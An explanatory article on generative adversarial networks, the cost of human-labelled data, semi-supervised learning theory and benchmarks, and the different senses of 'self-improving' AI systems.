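# Generative adversarial learning, the need for human-labelled data, and self-improving systems

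## How adversarial training works, and what "self-improving" can mean

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them step by step to reduce some measure of error. In a GAN, the generator makes artificial examples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator scores how likely an example is to be real, meaning that it came from a collection of actual data and not from the generator. If training goes well, the generator eventually produces examples that the discriminator cannot tell apart from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method when the most striking successes of neural networks came from examples that people had labelled.

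A GAN needs no such labelling, because a computer can keep track of which pictures came from the collection and which came from the generator. This makes the method attractive to people who want machines to learn with less human help. It also suggests that two networks training against each other might form a system that improves itself. These two ideas need separate evidence, because a method can need far fewer human labels and still depend entirely on something outside itself to determine which answers are right.

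### Labels and their price

A label is the answer a person attaches to a training example, such as the name of the object in a photograph, "hostile" or "not hostile" for a comment, or an outline around every car in a street scene. The time needed to label an example varies greatly with the kind of answer. Annotators labelled images pixel by pixel for *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a set of street photographs for training driving software. A finely labelled image took more than an hour and a half on average, including checking. A rough version took under seven minutes, and 97% of the pixels it covered received the same class as in the fine version, so most of the extra time went on exact boundaries and the parts the rough version left blank. Labelling takes even longer when the scene was photographed in bad conditions. Annotators spent 11,827 hours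 on the 2,500 images in *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset built around uncertain scenes, which is close to five hours per image.

Labelling medical data is expensive because it requires highly paid specialists. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for deciding when hospitals should adopt AI, includes a costing for a training set of 835 cases. A radiologist needed about 22 minutes per case. That time accounted for 16.28 of the 25.22 Canadian dollars spent per case on preparation and training, excluding computing. Labelling's true share is probably higher, because the costing uses a radiologist wage of about 45 dollars an hour, almost the same as the engineer's.

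Hourly rates also leave out much of the cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and language models at interpreting the word "they", reports a nominal payment to online workers of $40.98 per 100 examples. Discarding unreliable workers' answers raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), the largest single expense was training the annotators, who typically needed one and a half to three paid months to reach 90% accuracy.

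For short texts, though, the price of a label has fallen sharply. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and a large one can follow written labelling instructions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had both people and the model GPT-5.2 label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Each human label cost about 8.3 cents, and each GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. Small classifiers trained on the model's 24,774 labels beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human ones, at roughly a tenth of the total cost. The advantage depended on asking the model the same two yes-or-no questions as the people, and it disappeared when the team asked the model a single broad question instead. The team still paid people to label the 1,200 comments used to tune and test every classifier.

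In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap. Radiologists needed 32.8 hours and about €1,230 to extract 14 facts from each of 2,923 written reports. Hand-written rules, with a language model for the cases where the rules failed, cost 40 cents on average for the whole set and scored 98.5%, compared with the radiologists' 95.0%. The accuracy comparison is somewhat suspect because the reference answers were the rules' own output, which two radiologists corrected only where the rules had reported a failure. The combined method was therefore bound to agree with most of the answer key. This does not affect the cost difference.

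Both studies still relied on people, who set the standard for judging results instead of supplying the training examples. The language models had also already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Because both studies concern text, they provide little evidence about the cost of labelling images pixel by pixel, as with a foggy street scene.

### Ways of learning with many labels, few or none

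Supervised learning on 60,000 images of handwritten digits uses a label for every image. The network predicts a digit, and training compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones, such as 100 with labels and 59,900 without. The unlabelled images can still help because they show which shapes occur and which resemble each other. Whether they help in a given case depends on conditions that the theory has to specify.

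Self-supervised learning uses a task whose answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it. A program can hide part of an image and train a network to fill it in, or hide the next word of a sentence and train a network to predict it, which is the first stage of training a language model. Researchers hope the network develops useful features, internal descriptions of its inputs that other tasks can reuse, so that a person who later wants a digit classifier needs only a handful of labels. The original GAN also works without human labels, and researchers usually classify it as unsupervised learning, the broader term for learning from unlabelled data.

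Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action turned out. Training then makes highly rewarded actions more likely.

### The adversarial game, step by step

The generator turns noise, a list of random numbers z, into an example G(z), such as a 28-by-28 grid of grey values. At first the grid looks like static. The discriminator takes an example x, with no label showing its source, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real.

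Each round of training has two updates. To update the discriminator, the program draws a small batch of real examples and a small batch of generated ones, then adjusts the discriminator's parameters so that scores rise on the real batch and fall on the generated batch. To update the generator, the program generates examples from fresh noise, scores them with the discriminator, and works out how a slight change to each grey value would change the score. It then passes that information back through the generator and adjusts the generator's parameters so that its examples score higher. This second update doesn't use the real images, and Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. He compares this to a strange kind of reinforcement learning, in which the generator receives information about how to increase its reward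 as well as the reward itself, and the reward rule keeps changing because the discriminator is learning too.

In a well-known analogy, Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition improves both sides until nobody can distinguish the fake notes from genuine ones.

A single quantity, the value function, describes the game:

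V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real examples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise z

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. V cannot exceed zero because logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative. It approaches zero only when the discriminator scores real examples near 1 and generated ones near 0.

For any fixed generator it is possible to work out the best discriminator exactly. Write p_data(x) for the density of real examples at a point x, which measures how thickly they cluster there, and p_model(x) for the density of generated ones. The best score is

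D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x))

If the real density at some point is 0.3 and the generated density is 0.1, that point contributes 0.3 log D + 0.1 log(1 − D) to the value function. Setting the slope to zero gives 0.3/D = 0.1/(1 − D), so D = 0.75. This means that if the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated examples, three out of four near this point are real. The generator therefore produces too few examples where the discriminator's score is above 0.5 and too many where it is below. If the generated density at this point rises to 0.3, matching the real density, the score falls to 0.5.

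Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has exactly one solution when the networks can represent any function. Against the best discriminator, the value equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when it reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then scores every input one half. They also proved that training reaches this solution, assuming that the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and that each update changes the generated distribution directly. The proof does not apply to real updates, which change network parameters instead.

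In another departure from the formula, which the same paper recommended, the generator is trained in practice to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator rejects crude fakes with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is then almost flat. If a fake scores 0.01, a small change in the discriminator's raw output (the number it computes before converting it to a probability) changes log(1 − D) at a rate of only 0.01, while log D changes at a rate of 0.99. Raising log D therefore gives the generator a usable signal early in training, and the resting point stays the same.

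### Why training can go in circles

In ordinary training, the error measure is fixed and each step lowers it a little. Adversarial training is a game between two networks, so a step that improves one network's position can worsen the other's. In a simple example, one player adjusts x to lower the product xy, while the other adjusts y to raise it. Both players stop adjusting only when x = 0 and y = 0.

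If both players follow the slope, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so with infinitely small steps the pair circles the resting point forever at its starting distance. Real training takes finite steps, and if the step size is 0.1 and both players move at once, each update multiplies that distance by the square root of 1.01. After 100 updates the pair is about 64% further away than when it began. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, show that no ordinary choice of step sizes brings the pair to the resting point, though taking turns can produce an endless cycle instead of an outward spiral. They get convergence by having a player occasionally step the wrong way, because over pairs of steps the backward and forward moves combine into motion towards the resting point. Their guarantee covers games with a regular, bowl-like shape,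 which a game between two deep networks lacks.

A real GAN has millions of parameters and the toy example has only two, but similar behaviour appears in both. Goodfellow reports that GANs often seem to oscillate, moving from one kind of sample to another without settling. The same risk of cycling and divergence arises outside image generation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) addresses it in training graders that score a language model's reasoning step by step, and adds a penalty term so that convergence can again be proved.

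The most common harmful form of this instability is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of example. (Model collapse is a separate problem that affects successive models trained on earlier models' output.) If a digit generator happens to make convincing 1s, its updates push it to make more of them. The discriminator then starts to rate 1s in general as more likely to be fake, the generator's updates shift it to 7s, and the cycle continues without the generator ever covering all ten digits. Goodfellow explains this by the order in which the two networks are optimised. A generator optimised against every reply the discriminator could make has to copy the full distribution, whereas one optimised against a fixed discriminator does best by mapping every noise input to the single highest-scoring point. Training both networks in small steps does not clearly favour either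 order, and it often behaves like the second.

In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) identified another reason a generator can keep producing identical outputs. The discriminator processes each example separately, so its signal cannot push those outputs apart. They let the discriminator compare examples within a batch, which allowed it to detect a lack of variety and improved the generated images.

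Such repairs piled up for years, and GANs got a reputation for needing tricks. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that this reputation is out of date. Their discriminator scores each fake relative to a real example, and two penalties keep its scores from changing too steeply around real and generated examples. The penalties help because any slope left in the score once the generator matches the data would push it away again. On a test set with 1,000 distinct combinations of digits, a generator trained with the new loss and both penalties produced all 1,000, while one trained with the classic loss and the same penalties produced 693. With only the penalty on real examples, training broke down early under either loss. These results are good evidence that mode collapse can be treated and is not inherent to adversarial training. The accompanying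 proof guarantees convergence only when the two networks start near the solution. The experiment also relied on labels, because counting the combinations required a classifier that had already learned to tell digits apart.

### Where the free answer comes from

The discriminator is an ordinary supervised learner. Its training examples are labelled 1 if they came from the dataset and 0 if they came from the generator. The program can assign these labels automatically because it tracks where each example came from, but only after someone has collected real data and decided what to include. If a GAN is trained on photographs of bedrooms and a tenth of them are blurred, a tenth of a perfect generator's output will also be blurred.

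No person has to label examples as real or generated, but "real" only means "drawn from this collection". The label doesn't indicate whether a chest X-ray shows a tumour or a sentence is true. To train a system to diagnose X-rays, someone has to name the conditions in at least some examples. The 2014 paper suggested, only as future work, that features from the discriminator might help classifiers when labels are scarce. Salimans and colleagues later trained one network both to classify examples and to detect generated ones, by adding a "generated" class to the classifier.

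The training data also limits how far a GAN can improve. The generator's training signal comes from the difference between its output and the data, so it disappears when the two match. A GAN can improve for a long time, but the end point is a faithful copy of the data people collected, and the value function doesn't reward going beyond that.

### Three claims under one name

"Self-improving" covers a range of quite different achievements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the word attached to everything from a model that revises its own draft to systems that carry out AI research. For the evidence on adversarial and self-supervised methods, it helps to separate three claims:

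1. A fixed task needs fewer labels.
2. A system raises its own performance by training on material it made.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier.

The claim that a method needs fewer labels is the easiest to test. Researchers fix a task and a level of accuracy, then count the labels each method needs to reach it. Needing fewer labels would be valuable, since an image can take five hours to label and labellers may need a three-month training course. But a classifier that saves money by reaching the old accuracy with 100 labels instead of 60,000 may never improve after that.

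Training on self-made material needs a different test, which compares the system's performance before and after training on problems it did not write. The source of the judgment matters as much as the source of the examples. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as relative to an evaluator, meaning whatever decides what counts as better. The evaluator may be a verifier, which checks the output independently of the model's own judgments, for example by running a program or checking a proof. If the evaluator is the model itself, training can make it more confident in its mistakes. A system that makes, judges and learns from its own material with no human check is called a closed loop. A GAN's generator also learns from scores of its own output, but those scores depend on real data, so the loop is not closed in this sense.

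The claim that each improvement makes the next one easier is much stronger. Suppose every round of self-training takes the same resources, and the gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The system improves in every round, but its total gain never exceeds 20 points, and each further point takes more resources than the last. For improvement to compound, a gain in ability has to reduce the resources needed for the next gain, for instance because a better model designs better training methods. This is what recursive self-improvement means here. Chen and colleagues trace the idea back to I. J. Good's argument about an "intelligence explosion", made decades before any system could attempt it. Rising test scores are not enough to establish it, since larger computers, more data or more engineers could produce the same curve. The evidence has to measure the resources each gain took and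 show that the system's own earlier improvements reduced them.

The survey makes a slightly different distinction, between systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator and systems that also rewrite the standard used to judge their improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers concern the first kind. The survey notes that the most advanced work happens inside companies and becomes visible only when they publish, so the count describes the open literature better than it describes the frontier. Whether a system rewrites its standard also doesn't determine whether its improvements compound. A system could get steadily faster at finding better algorithms while a fixed test decided which were better, and a system that rewrote its own standard could keep changing it for years without getting better at anything.

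## Theory: when unlabelled and generated examples can replace labels

Unlabelled data show which inputs occur and how often, but not the answer for any of them. Suppose the data are points on a page that form two rings, one inside the other, and each ring is a class. A million unlabelled points would trace both rings precisely, but they would look the same if the classes were swapped. A program therefore cannot tell which ring is which class until a person labels at least one point. After that, the number of labels that the unlabelled points save depends on how the shape of the data relates to the answers.

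### The cluster assumption

Most semi-supervised methods rely on some form of the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs in the same dense group have the same answer. A related assumption, low-density separation, holds that the boundary between classes lies where examples are rare. Both assumptions hold for the rings. A supervised program with one labelled point from each ring might draw a straight line halfway between the two points and cut through both rings. A program that first traces the rings can apply each label to the whole ring it came from and classify every point correctly.

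The saving can be very large. If half the points lie on each ring and a person labels ten points at random, the chance that all ten fall on the same ring is 1 in 512, and every further label halves it. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019), a survey of the theory, describes exponential improvement of this kind for methods that make strong assumptions about clusters. Without such assumptions, the gap between a trained classifier and the best available one normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

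At the other extreme, suppose a coin toss decides the class of each of 1,000 cards. A program that knows how often each card turns up learns nothing from this about the class of a card it has no label for. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) covers any finite set of inputs, provided that every assignment of classes is possible. It proves that any supervised method that fits its training labels needs no more labels than the best semi-supervised method, if the supervised method is allowed twice the error and twice the chance of failure.

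Real data lie somewhere between the rings and the cards, and the cluster assumption can mislead even when each class forms a single clump. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives the example of two bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 and 2, each containing a single class. The best boundary is at 1, but the curves overlap so much that the combined data are also densest there. A program that looks for a boundary where the data are sparse will put it somewhere else. With curves of different widths, centred at 0 and 4, there is a sparse region between the classes, but a boundary at its sparsest point produces about a quarter more errors than the best boundary. In an extreme case constructed in the paper, it produces twice as many. A supervised program that ignored the unlabelled data would do better with a modest number of labels.

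### How many labels unlabelled data can save

Ben-David and colleagues also asked what unlabelled data can guarantee without assumptions about how the labels relate to the clusters. In their simplest case, every input is a number and an unknown cutoff separates the two classes. A supervised method can put its cutoff at the largest labelled example from the lower class. To get the error below ε with a failure probability of at most δ, it needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels, or 300 for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

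A semi-supervised method can use unlabelled data to place its cutoff better. It finds the gap between the largest labelled example of the lower class and the smallest of the upper class, and puts the cutoff at the median of the unlabelled data in that gap. This needs at most (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) labels, or 185 in the same example. Ben-David and colleagues proved that for small errors no semi-supervised method can reduce the number of labels much further, even with perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, because stretching the number line can turn two clear clusters into one even spread without changing the task of finding the cutoff. Clusters save labels only if there is a reason to expect the cutoff to fall between them.

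They conjectured that the saving never exceeds a constant factor for any given family of classifiers, whatever the distribution of inputs. This is only partly right. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) describes a family that no supervised method can learn but a semi-supervised method can. Each input is a list of yes-or-no attributes, of any length, and its label is the value of one attribute, which the program has to identify. Unlabelled lists reveal which attributes are almost always "no". The program can discard all of those, because if one of them did determine the label, always guessing "no" would be nearly right. It then needs only a few labels to choose among the rest. Without the unlabelled lists, no finite number of labels is enough for every distribution in the example.

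For less flexible families, Darnstädt and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in which the factor depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. An example given with the 2019 proof about finite sets shows that this factor can grow without limit as the inputs gain attributes.

These results describe the worst case, and unlabelled data can help much more on particular problems. Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, identified large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning significantly outperforms supervised learning with a limited number of examples. *Relatively Smart* (2026) summarises the field in similar terms, saying that unlabelled data do not improve worst-case error rates when the distribution can be anything, but can bring drastic gains for individual distributions. Its sequel,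 *Relatively Smart II* (2026), asks separately whether unlabelled data contain enough information to reduce the number of labels needed and whether a program can use that information in a reasonable amount of computing time. Earlier work tended to treat these as one question. Achieving a reduction that is possible in theory may require a much more complicated procedure than ordinary training.

### Causes and effects

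One way to predict whether unlabelled data will help is to ask whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, start from the idea that a mechanism in nature does not depend on what goes into it. For example, the cellular machinery that splices genetic sequences works the same way whichever sequences a species has. If the task is to predict the splicing from the sequence, a million more unlabelled sequences would add information only about the inputs, not the machinery, so they should not help.

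With handwritten digits, causation goes in the reverse direction, from label to image. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. The images come from ten different intentions, so their distribution contains some information about the classes, and there is some reason for the cluster assumption to hold. The same reasoning suggests that unlabelled scans should help with diagnosis when the disease causes what the scan shows.

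Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea on other researchers' published results, but proved no theorems. They used their own judgement to sort the data sets by whether the input caused the answer or the answer caused the input. In seven regression tasks where the answer caused the input, adding unlabelled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give with seven cases). In nine tasks where the input caused the answer, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523). These results support the hypothesis, but the samples are small, and failing to find a benefit in nine data sets is weak evidence that none exists.

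Many tasks mix the two directions. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) consider predicting a disease from risk factors, which help cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. They argue that a program should look for clusters of symptoms among people with the same risk factors instead of clusters in the whole data set. Mey and Loog qualify the causal argument by noting that even if the inputs reveal nothing about the mechanism, they show which inputs are common, and a classifier can reduce its average error by being accurate on those. This effect halves the labels needed in the cutoff problem and requires no link between clusters and classes.

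### A classifier with one extra class

A GAN offers a particular way to use unlabelled data. Salimans and colleagues, whose classifier with an added "generated" class came up in the previous section, started from an ordinary classifier for K classes. Such a classifier computes a score for each class, l₁ to l_K, and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Adding class K + 1, "generated", adds one more score. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the extra score can stay fixed at 0. Writing Z for the sum of e^l over the K real classes, the probability that an input is real is

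D(x) = Z / (Z + 1)

The classifier therefore doubles as a discriminator, with no additional network. Its loss, which training reduces, is

L = − average of log p(correct class | real) over labelled examples
− average of log D(x) over unlabelled real examples
− average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise z

The first line is ordinary supervised learning. The other two are the GAN's value function with its sign reversed, and they need no labels.

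With three classes and an image whose scores are (2, 0, 0), Z = 7.39 + 1 + 1 = 9.39, and the probability that the image is real is 9.39/10.39, or 0.90. Given that it is real, the probability of class one is 7.39/9.39, or 0.79. If the image is labelled class one, it adds 0.24 to the first average. If it is real but unlabelled, it adds only 0.10 to the second, because the classifier already gives it a 0.90 probability of being real. If it came from the generator, it adds 2.34 to the third, and training will push its scores down strongly.

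An unlabelled real image has to belong to one of the K classes, so training raises Z without specifying which class should account for the rise. The slope of log D with respect to a class score equals that class's share of Z multiplied by 1 − D. In the example, this is 0.076 for class one and 0.010 for each of the others, so training on the unlabelled image pushes up the leading class's score about seven times as strongly as either rival's. This helps if the current guess is right but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong.

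Salimans and colleagues found that the method worked but could not fully explain how. Their most realistic digits came from a generator trained against a discriminator that compared images within a batch. People could tell those digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, yet that generator was useless for training the classifier. A generator trained only to match the average features of real images made visibly fake digits but produced a good classifier.

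### Why a perfect generator adds nothing

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, offered an explanation. They first considered a perfect generator, whose images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The best possible discriminator then outputs one half everywhere. Any classifier can satisfy this condition without changing its class decisions. In the example above, subtracting 2.24 from each of the three real scores gives (−0.24, −2.24, −2.24). This makes Z = 1 and D = 0.5, but the probability of class one, given that the image is real, is still 0.79.

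A sufficiently flexible network can make this adjustment for every image. A classifier that fits its few labelled examples but calls every unlabelled 4 a 9 can therefore reach the lowest possible loss, just like a classifier that gets everything right. With a perfect generator, the two GAN terms don't favour the correct classifier. Training might still find a good classifier, since the result only concerns which classifiers minimise the loss, but any such benefit would come from the training procedure and not from the generated images.

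Dai and colleagues then considered a generator that fills the gaps between the classes and avoids the dense regions where real examples lie. They call it a complement generator. Their setting is the feature space, in which an image's features are the coordinates of a point and each class score is a weighted sum of those coordinates. They proved that a classifier trained against such a generator gets every dense region right, under conditions that come down to these:

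- The dense regions of different classes are separate, and each contains at least one labelled example.
- Generated examples cover all of the space between those regions.
- Training gets every labelled example right, makes all class scores negative on generated examples, and makes at least one class score positive on every unlabelled real example.

To prove this, suppose the classifier mistakes a 4 in a dense region for a 9. The score for 9 is then positive at that point, as it is at a correctly labelled 9. Because the score is a weighted sum of coordinates, it must be positive everywhere on the straight line between the two points. But that line crosses the gap between the classes, where the generated examples have forced every class score to zero or below. This is a contradiction, so the classifier cannot make that mistake.

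Training with the generated examples in effect enforces the cluster assumption. The classifier learns to label the gaps between clusters as "generated", so the boundary between classes has to run through those gaps.

The conditions are demanding in practice. The loss rewards a high Z on real images, which does not require any score to be positive. Scores of (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) give Z = 1.82 and a real probability of 0.65, so the classifier rates the image as real but gives all three classes equal probability. Dai and colleagues added a term that rewards decisive classification, which improved results on photographs of house numbers but worsened them on handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. When they checked the signs of the scores on two data sets, more than 90% of test images and generated images satisfied the conditions. This is reassuring, but the theorem assumes that all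 training examples satisfy them.

Covering the gaps is harder still. With only 20 features and ten positions along each, there are 10²⁰ places to cover, and a generator with mode collapse produces examples in few of them. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to make the generator's output more varied, and used a separate model of image density to keep generated digits away from real ones. On house numbers, the density model made almost no difference because the generator's images were already so unlike real ones.

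The features also come from training, so with very few labels the classes may not form separate regions. In *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) re-ran the method on handwritten digits and got 99% accuracy with 100 labels but only 68% with 20.

Realistic generated images can still be useful. The theorem about perfect generators applies to the loss with K + 1 classes, and other designs use generated images differently. In Triple GAN, a generator makes images for a given class, and a separate classifier trains on the resulting image-label pairs. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) combines the two approaches by using realistic pairs as extra training examples and unrealistic images to position the decision boundary.

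### How much a discriminator can enforce

Adversarial training is far from guaranteeing a perfect generator. The 2014 proof that a GAN's best solution reproduces the data distribution exactly assumed a discriminator that could represent any function. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a discriminator with only p parameters can't reliably distinguish the real distribution from a generator that produces only about p/ε² different images, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest advantage the discriminator is allowed to have.

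The reason is that a discriminator with p parameters can implement only a limited variety of tests. On a large enough random sample of real images, the average result of every such test will be close to its average over all real images. A generator that only repeats the images in that sample will therefore pass every test. More real data does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. When the discriminator can do no better than guess, the generator has passed the available tests but may still be missing most of the variety in the data.

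With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, more than most image collections contain. The theorem shows that a lack of variety can go undetected, but not that real GANs lack variety to any serious degree. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) devised a test for this. It relies on the birthday paradox, which says that among 23 people there is a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of roughly √N will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang generated batches of images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected those pairs by eye.

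A standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced near-duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces. This suggests that it could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of photographs in its training set. A variant with an additional network that maps images back to noise needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. Another GAN, trained on small photographs of objects, produced duplicates within 50 images of cars or frogs and within 500 images of aeroplanes. The closest training images looked different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

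A generator that produced one image a tenth of the time and billions of others the rest of the time would quickly fail the test, though such repetition is also a fault. Judging duplicates by eye also works only when the images are sharp. Arora and Zhang found that variety increased roughly in line with the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory would suggest, but they described this experiment as crude. All of these GANs date from 2017 or earlier. The newer design of Huang and colleagues, which needs both its relative loss and its two penalties, missed none of the combinations in their digit test. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that discriminators designed for a specific family of generators can in principle detect missing variety.

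Training a classifier on generated images is risky because the generator may leave out rare cases. A generator trained on chest X-rays could fool its discriminator with convincing images of common conditions and never produce an unusual tumour.

### What generated examples can add

Suppose a generator did cover everything, and produced a million new images for a classifier to learn from. Information theory limits what those images could contain. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the data processing inequality states that processing data cannot increase it:

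I(true labelling rule; generated examples) ≤ I(true labelling rule; training data)

Without labels, one bit of uncertainty remains about which of the two rings belongs to which class. A single label from a person removes it, but a generator trained on the unlabelled points cannot reduce it, even by producing another million points on both rings.

A generator that labels its images faces the same limit. Li and colleagues trained Triple GAN on 20 labelled digits, and in one run the randomly chosen 4s looked like 9s. The generator then produced many 9s when it was set to make 4s, so its images could not correct the bad choice of labelled examples. Accuracy averaged 96% when the researchers picked representative examples by hand, compared with 77% when they chose examples at random.

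"Training data" in the inequality has to include everything that shaped the generator. If its makers first trained it on millions of captioned photographs, its images can carry information from those captions into a new task that has few labels. People wrote those captions, so the human contribution came at an earlier stage.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the inequality to current methods of training models on synthetic data. It concludes that such data can be effective only if something outside the model, such as a verifier or a fixed reference, also shapes them. Random noise does not count because it varies the output but is unrelated to the truth. The same condition matters for systems that train repeatedly on their own output. In a GAN, the outside influence is the collection of real examples.

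The inequality, however, assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, so it is less restrictive than it looks. The number 8,633 completely determines its two prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them down adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it helps anyone who cannot factorise the number in the time available. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure of information for learners with limited computing power, and shows that a fixed calculation can greatly increase the information available to such a learner. Generated examples can therefore help a classifier by supplying the results of computation it would otherwise have to do itself.

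Generated examples can also carry assumptions that a person has built into the method. Someone who knows that a slightly tilted 7 is still a 7 can have a program make tilted copies of every labelled digit, which stops a classifier from depending on the exact angle. The gap-filling images of Dai and colleagues work in a similar way. They make the classifier's decisions smoother within each cluster and move the boundaries into the spaces between clusters, although they contain no new facts about labels. How much this helps depends on whether the assumption is true. For the two bell curves centred at 0 and 2, the best boundary runs through the densest part of the data, so generated examples placed in sparse regions would not move the classifier's boundary there, however many were used.

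## Benchmark experiments with few labels

Only experiments can show whether real images fall into the separate clusters that these methods need. Most of these experiments share one design. Researchers take a fully labelled training set, keep the labels of a small random sample and hide the rest. They train a classifier on all the images and the remaining labels, then measure its test error, the percentage of images outside the training set that it misclassifies.

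Most of these experiments use one or more of three datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. SVHN has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images, all small colour photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. By convention, researchers keep 100 training labels on MNIST (about 0.2%), 1,000 on SVHN (about 1.4%) and 4,000 on CIFAR-10 (8%).

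This design fixes the number of labels and compares errors, so it doesn't directly show how many labels a method saves. Measuring that requires results at several label counts, which only some papers report.

### The 2016 results

Salimans and colleagues tested their classifier with an extra "generated" class on all three datasets. On MNIST they trained it ten times, with a different random choice of labelled digits each time. With 100 labels, ten for each digit, it averaged 93 errors on the 10,000 test images. Doubling the labels to 200 only lowered the average to 90. Halving them to 50 raised it to 221, and with only 20 labels it was 1,677, with a standard deviation of 452 between runs.

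The size of that last number may mean that the classifier still learned to sort the digits well from the unlabelled images, but that two labelled examples per digit were sometimes too few to name every group correctly. The test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, so swapping the names of two groups in an otherwise perfect sorting would cause about 2,000 errors. The averages alone can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the run in which Li and colleagues happened to draw labelled 4s that looked like 9s.

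On SVHN, the GAN's error was 18.4% with 500 labels, 8.1% with 1,000 and 6.2% with 2,000. The best earlier method in the comparison had 16.6% error with 1,000 labels, about twice the GAN's. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the GAN had 18.6% error, against 20.4% for the ladder network, a classifier that also learns to remove noise from its own internal layers. The GAN's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, more than the gap between the two methods, so someone with a single set of 4,000 labels could easily have done better with the ladder network. Increasing the number of labels on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 8,000 only lowered the GAN's error from 21.8% to 17.7%.

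### Feature matching

These scores depended on an unusual way of training the generator, which Salimans and colleagues named feature matching. Write f(x) for the list of numbers that an intermediate layer of the discriminator computes from an image x. The generator no longer tries to get high scores from the discriminator. Training instead reduces

‖ average of f(x) over real images − average of f(G(z)) over noise ‖²

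which is the squared distance between two lists of averages. If one feature averages 0.6 on the real images and 0.2 on the generated ones, it adds 0.16 to the loss, and training changes the generator to close the gap. The discriminator trains as usual, so it keeps looking for features that separate real images from generated ones. The generator has no single highest-scoring image to chase, which makes training more stable.

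Matching averages is a weak requirement. A batch in which half the images have a feature value of 0 and half have 1.2 also averages 0.6, even if no real image has either value. The generator can therefore achieve a low loss with images that look wrong. This happened on MNIST, but the resulting classifier was better than the one trained with a generator that made convincing digits.

Dai and colleagues proved a theorem that generated examples help by filling the gaps between classes. To see where feature matching places its examples, they used two-dimensional points arranged in four spirals, which they could plot. Many generated points landed on the spirals, and the rest scattered close around them. Real points were therefore in the majority on the spirals and in the minority just off them. A discriminator can learn this difference, and doing so pushes the class boundaries into the gaps.

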